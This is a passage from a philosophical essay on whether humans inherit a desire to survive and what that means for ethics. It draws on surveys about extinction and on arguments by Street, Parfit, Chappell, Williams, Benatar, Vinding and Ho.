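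How highly people rate preventing extinction depends a great deal on how they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about it on its own, 63% agreed that it should be the highest priority of governments and society. Another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

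Participants ranked preventing extinction low even though they thought there was a real chance of extinction. The typical American put the chance at 5% this century and said it would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority. For the typical Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%.

The low ranking is still weak evidence that people don't care about the species. Any disaster that killed everyone this century would kill many of the participants' children and perhaps the participants themselves. A 5% chance of that would be a far greater threat to an American family than murder, yet participants ranked law and order slightly higher. They presumably weren't using their own estimates when they ranked the issues. In one experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority.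 These participants then gave a much lower figure for extinction, typically 9.5% instead of 20%, but they didn't rank extinction any higher among the issues.

Calling extinction bad is also different from wanting to prevent it. Scheffler distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it, which includes being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. Someone may sincerely agree that it would be bad if a museum on another continent burned down, then never think about it again. Participants typically said that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, and guessed that 2% does now. But nobody asked them to give any of their own money, and letting them donate part of their survey fee would have better tested whether they wanted to prevent extinction.

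### Birth rates and the wish for children

In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children on average. They now have a little over two, close to the number that keeps a population steady, and women in South Korea have fewer than one. Some people take this as a sign that humans don't care whether the species continues.

Low birth rates would lead to extinction very slowly. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children from now on, instead of the 2.1 or so needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would become one million after 27 generations, or nearly 700 years. A couple can reasonably assume that stopping at one child makes no difference to whether humanity survives, so even a strong desire for it to survive would give them little reason to have a second.

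High birth rates in the past don't show that people wanted the species to continue either. Many couples had no reliable contraception, and many needed children to work on the farm or support them in old age.

People who want children usually want their own, or at least children they will bring up. If they only wanted the species to survive, a neighbour's baby would satisfy them almost as well, and a couple who couldn't conceive would take comfort in knowing how many babies other people were having. In James's novel, people with no babies to look after lavish attention on dolls and pets, which give them something to cuddle but do nothing to preserve humanity. Wanting children can also conflict with wanting the species to survive, as when a couple who would love a large family have no children because they think the planet is already too crowded for future generations.

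Where contraception is widely available, selection can act more directly on the wish for children. If people who want many children have more of them, and differences in that wish are partly genetic, the wish should become stronger over generations. Birth rates might then recover even if people cared no more than before about the survival of the species.

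## What the answer means for ethics

People who refuse a deadly risk usually think they have a good reason to refuse it. Moral philosophers ask whether beliefs like this are true, and some think that the answer depends partly on where the beliefs came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of this reasoning, which has two premises:

- A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
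- That process does not track the truth of such beliefs.

If both premises are true, the person isn't justified in holding the belief. Someone who decides by tossing a coin that a mushroom is safe to eat has no good reason to think so, although the mushroom may be safe. According to Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, many philosophers think natural selection is a similarly unreliable source of ethical beliefs. Selection favours an attitude for its effect on reproduction, and that effect would be the same if the associated ethical belief were false.

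Whether humans inherit a desire to survive matters to the first premise. If they don't, anyone who blames evolution for the belief that life is worth keeping may be wrong about its cause.

### Street's dilemma

The most discussed argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street lists six beliefs about reasons that people hold in very different cultures. The first is that if something would promote your survival, that is a reason in favour of it. Others are that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. A creature that believed the opposite would walk off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. Street concludes that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

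She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or what we have reason to do don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist has to say whether natural selection was related to those truths.

If natural selection's influence on our values had nothing to do with truths about value, Street argues, most of our beliefs about value are probably false. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. A realist may reply that people can correct their beliefs by thinking carefully. Street answers that people can test one value only against others, and if selection distorted nearly all of them, the values they test against are as unreliable as the ones they are testing.

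The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truth about reasons. Street thinks this is bad science because a simpler explanation is available. A reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove protects you without giving you any knowledge of value. Similarly, an ancestor who felt she had reason to flee danger would flee and live to have children, whether or not there was any independent truth about what she ought to do. Street therefore rejects realism and holds that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

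### Whether the concept argument damages the dilemma

If the concept argument is right, selection could not have directly given humans the belief that survival is a reason for action, because their ancestors couldn't represent survival.

Street had largely anticipated this. She accepts that genes probably don't explain why one person holds such a belief and another doesn't. She thinks animals inherit "more basic evaluative tendencies", which need no language or reflection. A bird feels a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel that a threat to its infant demands a response. Full judgements came much later, when humans could put such feelings into words and question them. So selection shaped those judgements only indirectly, through its direct effect on the tendencies.

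This answer works better for children than for survival. The bird is drawn towards its chicks, and a human parent's belief that she should feed her children is also about offspring. Street also says that when an action would promote a chimpanzee's survival, the chimpanzee experiences it as called for. But a chimpanzee that climbs a tree to escape a leopard may feel only that climbing is called for. It would then have many tendencies that promote survival without any of them being about survival. To get from these tendencies to the belief that survival is a reason to act, someone has to notice what they have in common, and Street's account does not require that step to be inherited.

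Survival looks like an unusual case under her own test of influence. She argues that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our judgements would have differed too. If we had evolved like social insects, for example, we might have valued our own survival only as far as it helped the community. But we would still have judged that we had a reason to stay alive, because we would have had work to do. Almost any creature that makes plans and understands death would reach that judgement. The belief that survival is good for its own sake is less common and more likely to depend on our particular history.

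The damage to Street's dilemma is small, because survival is only one of her six examples. She could drop it and keep the beliefs about children and returning favours. Selection also very probably helped to produce the love that makes a mother want to stay alive to bring up her daughter. If that love is no guide to what is really valuable, we can't trust her belief that she should stay alive for her daughter's sake either.

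### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit, who believed in objective truths about reasons, answered arguments like Street's in *On What Matters* (2011). He accepted that nobody could show that selection had led people to true beliefs about reasons without assuming that some of those beliefs were true. But he compared this challenge to a despot's demand for proof that a clock is right without any assumptions about the time. Nobody could meet that demand, even if the clock were right.

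Parfit then conceded that if evolution had produced most of our beliefs about reasons, this would count strongly against the view that we can recognise which of them are credible. *Knowing What Matters* (Chappell 2012) quotes and criticises this concession. Parfit therefore tried to show that evolution hadn't produced most of these beliefs. One of his examples was the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. An ancestor who acted on it would have fed strangers' children as readily as her own, and so would probably have had fewer surviving children.

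The belief that we have reason to survive is a harder case for Parfit, since we would expect selection to favour it. The concept argument would help him because, if selection never attached a desire to the idea of survival, people may have reached the belief by thinking about what they would lose by dying.

However, Chappell points out that if evolution didn't cause a belief, some other natural process did. Parfit held that truths about reasons don't cause anything, so they can't have caused the belief. A child may learn from her parents that life is precious, but it is no clearer why upbringing should lead people to the truth than why selection should. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) quotes Parfit's answer, from the third volume of his book, that we don't yet know enough about these other causes to assume that they are all unrelated to the truth. Chappell asks what natural cause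 could be related to the truth in the right way. He thinks Parfit needlessly made his position depend on an unsettled question in biology.

Chappell's own defence is that the origin of a belief about value is never in itself a reason to give it up. In later work, Street compared the realist to someone who insists, against enormous odds, that she has won the lottery. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal odds because a chance process picks the winner, but no chance process decided whether pain is bad. He thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and sees nothing in Street's argument to change his mind. He admits that this wouldn't persuade a committed sceptic.

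The defence is more convincing for pain than for survival. Hardly anyone doubts that agony is bad, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a longer life is good apart from what it contains. A realist who simply trusts her own judgement therefore has weaker grounds for claiming that survival itself is good.

If Street is right that value depends on attitudes, the origin of the desire to survive matters less than whether it is stable. Street describes one such view, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she does after bringing all her values and beliefs into agreement. On this view, someone whose desire to live would last through that process has a reason to live, wherever the desire came from. A desire that comes and goes with her mood is less likely to last.

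### What gives a person reason to go on

In a 1973 essay on immortality, Bernard Williams asked what could make it reasonable to want more life. Many desires, such as wanting a tooth fixed, can't do this because a person has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. Williams called a desire *categorical* if it doesn't depend on that assumption. A woman who wants to finish a history of her town, or to see her son through school, has a reason to stay alive. Williams distinguished such desires from a bare drive to stay alive, which could keep someone going without giving her anything to live for.

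If humans have no bare desire to survive, and reasons depend on what people want, then their reasons for living have to come from categorical desires, which are desires that aren't conditional on being alive. Death would then be bad for someone mainly because it prevents her from getting what she wants in this way. It would be worse for a person with a half-written book than for one who had finished everything she cared about.

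In 1981 the philosopher Ruth Cigman argued that death is no misfortune for a creature without categorical desires. A cow wants grass when it is hungry, but presumably has no project that it needs next year to complete. On Cigman's view, being killed painlessly is therefore no misfortune for a healthy cow. Many people find this hard to believe. Thomas Nagel had already offered an alternative in 1970, arguing that death is bad because it deprives the one who dies of the good things that more life would have contained. On his view, the cow loses years of grazing, whether or not it looked forward to them or had a desire to survive, inherited or otherwise.

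Williams also thought that categorical desires would eventually run out. In his example, taken from a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir and remained 42 for three centuries. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses another dose. With a bare desire to survive, she might have gone on wanting to live despite her boredom. But someone who keeps finding new interests would not end up in her position, and Williams's critics have doubted that boredom like hers is inevitable.

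We should be careful about applying this to people in despair, because most suicidal crises pass. A depressed woman who can't feel interest in her son's future this month may still care about it deeply, so her present feelings are a poor guide to whether she has anything to live for.

### Benatar on the value of life

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms a person. He thinks most people are glad to be alive because they overrate their lives. He says they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, get used to misfortune, and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. He adds that evolution would favour this optimism, because people who judged their lives as harshly as he does would be less inclined to go on living or have children. On this argument, our attachment to life is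 poor evidence that life is good.

Benatar thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, and he regards death as a further harm, so he doesn't conclude that people should end their lives.

Benatar's argument is weaker if people don't inherit an attachment to life. A man who wants to live because he enjoys his work and loves his wife can point to what he values. To discredit his attachment, Benatar would have to show that the work and the marriage are less good than they seem. It wouldn't be enough to say that evolution made the man cling to life regardless of how good it is.

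But much of the argument remains, because genes could make people cheerful without involving any concept of death. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for perhaps a third of the differences in how satisfied people are with their lives. A cheerful person will expect more from the years ahead, and so will want them more. Heritability doesn't show that people are *too* cheerful, though. Benatar's evidence about memory and comparison would still have to establish that, and it would count just as much if culture had caused the bias.

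The evidence that people get used to misfortune helps him less. A patient who is miserable for six months after losing the use of her legs, and then enjoys her life again, may be right that her life has improved.

Debunking also has limits that apply wherever the desire came from. As Kahane stresses, it can remove a reason for believing something but can't show that the belief is false. If our attachment to life is no evidence that life is good, it doesn't follow that life is bad. Benatar needs other premises to show that, including that pain is bad, and selection shaped our dislike of pain more directly than it could have shaped any view about death. Kahane argues more generally that philosophers can't easily use evolution to discredit only the values they reject, because if the method works, it probably discredits most other values too.

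He quotes a related argument from Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who say evolution makes us care more about "our own pain and death" than about other people's. They think this explains why we believe we have a special reason to care about our own, without assuming that we have any insight into such a reason. If the concept argument is right, their explanation is stronger for pain than for death.

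### Vinding on other people's deaths

Vinding's *Darwinian Intuitions and the Moral Status of Death* is mostly about how we feel when someone in our own group dies. Many people say that only conscious experience matters in itself. Yet they think it tragic when an early death reduces how much a friend experiences, and are pleased when a good night's sleep does the same. Suppose one woman lives to 90 and sleeps eight hours a night, while another lives to 72 and sleeps four. Both are awake for 60 years. If those years are equally good, someone who values only experience should think neither woman worse off, but most of us would feel sorrier for the one who died at 72.

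Vinding's evolutionary explanation is that sleep makes a member of the group more useful to the others, whereas a dead member can't help them. He concludes that we greatly overestimate how bad death is in itself, though he still thinks it is bad because of its consequences.

Another explanation doesn't involve evolution. Someone who falls asleep wakes up and carries on with what she was doing, but death ends it. The woman who lives to 90 may also see her great-grandchildren, whom the other woman never meets. Anyone who cares about such things, and not just about hours of consciousness, has a reason to treat sleep and death differently. Vinding's puzzle may therefore show only that few people value experience alone.

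He predicts that we should be sadder when a young person who could contribute a lot dies than when an old person who couldn't dies. Testing this could help to decide between the explanations. In 1989 Charles Crawford and colleagues had asked Canadian adults to imagine how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. The estimates rose through childhood and peaked in adolescence, much as reproductive value does. They correlated at 0.64 with the reproductive value of Canadians at each age, and at 0.92 with that of the !Kung, a people of southern Africa who lived by hunting and gathering.

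This fits Vinding's account better than the idea that we count lost years, since a baby loses more years than a teenager. But a teenager also has plans and friendships that a baby lacks, which could explain the same pattern up to adolescence. The participants were also guessing about imaginary parents, so their answers may not match how people actually grieve.

The concept argument hardly affects this part of Vinding's case, since an ancestor didn't need to think about her own death to become attached to a companion and be distressed when he was gone. The argument does affect his next step. He suspects that many people put survival first even if life contains mostly suffering, and he traces this ethic to an evolved "urge for survival at virtually any cost". Selection should not normally have produced such an urge for one's own survival, as the mother at the river shows, and it is even less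 able to produce one for the survival of the species. He also mentions survival of the group and bloodline, which selection could more easily have led people to value.

If people do hold that ethic, they may have learned it, and a critic could then explain it by history instead of evolution. Kahane quotes Peter Singer's suggestion that we may think as we do about suicide and voluntary euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years, but Kahane calls such histories sketchy speculation at best. Vinding argues it is implausible that survival is worth any amount of extreme suffering. People can assess that claim without knowing where their desire to live came from.

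### Survival as the end of every living thing

Some philosophers think survival is good for a living thing whether or not it wants to survive. In *A Defense of Egoism*, Ho (2017) argues that survival is the only ultimate end of every living thing, so human well-being consists only in survival. He uses this to defend egoism, the view that self-interest is the sole standard of right action.

Ho's main opponents are followers of Aristotle, such as Philippa Foot, who judge a living thing by the standards of its species. On Foot's view, an oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't help with the hunt. For these philosophers, the end of a living thing includes reproducing and helping others in the ways typical of its species. Ho replies that facts outside an organism are irrelevant to its ultimate end. He counts growth as part of that end because he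 regards it as a way for an organism to sustain itself, but he excludes reproduction.

Neither of the sceptics' arguments counts against this view. An oak can have survival as its end without having a brain, and Ho rejects the psychological theory that people always pursue their own interests. Even if everyone stopped wanting to live, he could still say that survival was good for them.

But biology gives Ho little support for singling out survival. Biologists often define a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it, and by that standard much of a Pacific salmon's body has the function of getting it upstream to spawn and die. Ho can use a different notion of an end, since he isn't describing what selection favours, but he then needs a separate argument that organisms have such ends and that these don't include reproduction.

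Benefit doesn't always depend on desire. We say that water is good for an oak and drought is bad for it, although the oak doesn't want anything. This gives some appeal to inferring what is good for an organism from its end. But little can go well or badly for an oak apart from its growth and survival, while a person can also be lonely, in pain or in love. Even if survival is all that matters for the oak, we can't infer that it is all that matters for a person.

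Ho's conclusion also conflicts with what people choose for themselves. More than half of Tsevat's patients over 80 would have given up at least some of their remaining time for excellent health. If well-being consists only in survival, they were wrong about their own interests, unless better health counts as more survival. On that view, a woman who spends her last ten years in a coma would also be as well off as one who spends them with her family, if both are equally successful at staying alive.

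Lewis said that having an instinct doesn't settle whether one ought to follow it. Likewise, the last step, from self-interest to right action, needs its own defence. Ho defends it by arguing that egoism fits many ordinary intuitions about how to live, including some about helping others. The mother at the river is a difficult case for him, because egoism seems to imply that she should stay on the bank unless losing her son would endanger her life more than going in. Most people would think that she may go in, and many would admire her for it, even if they were sure that her body's purpose was survival.
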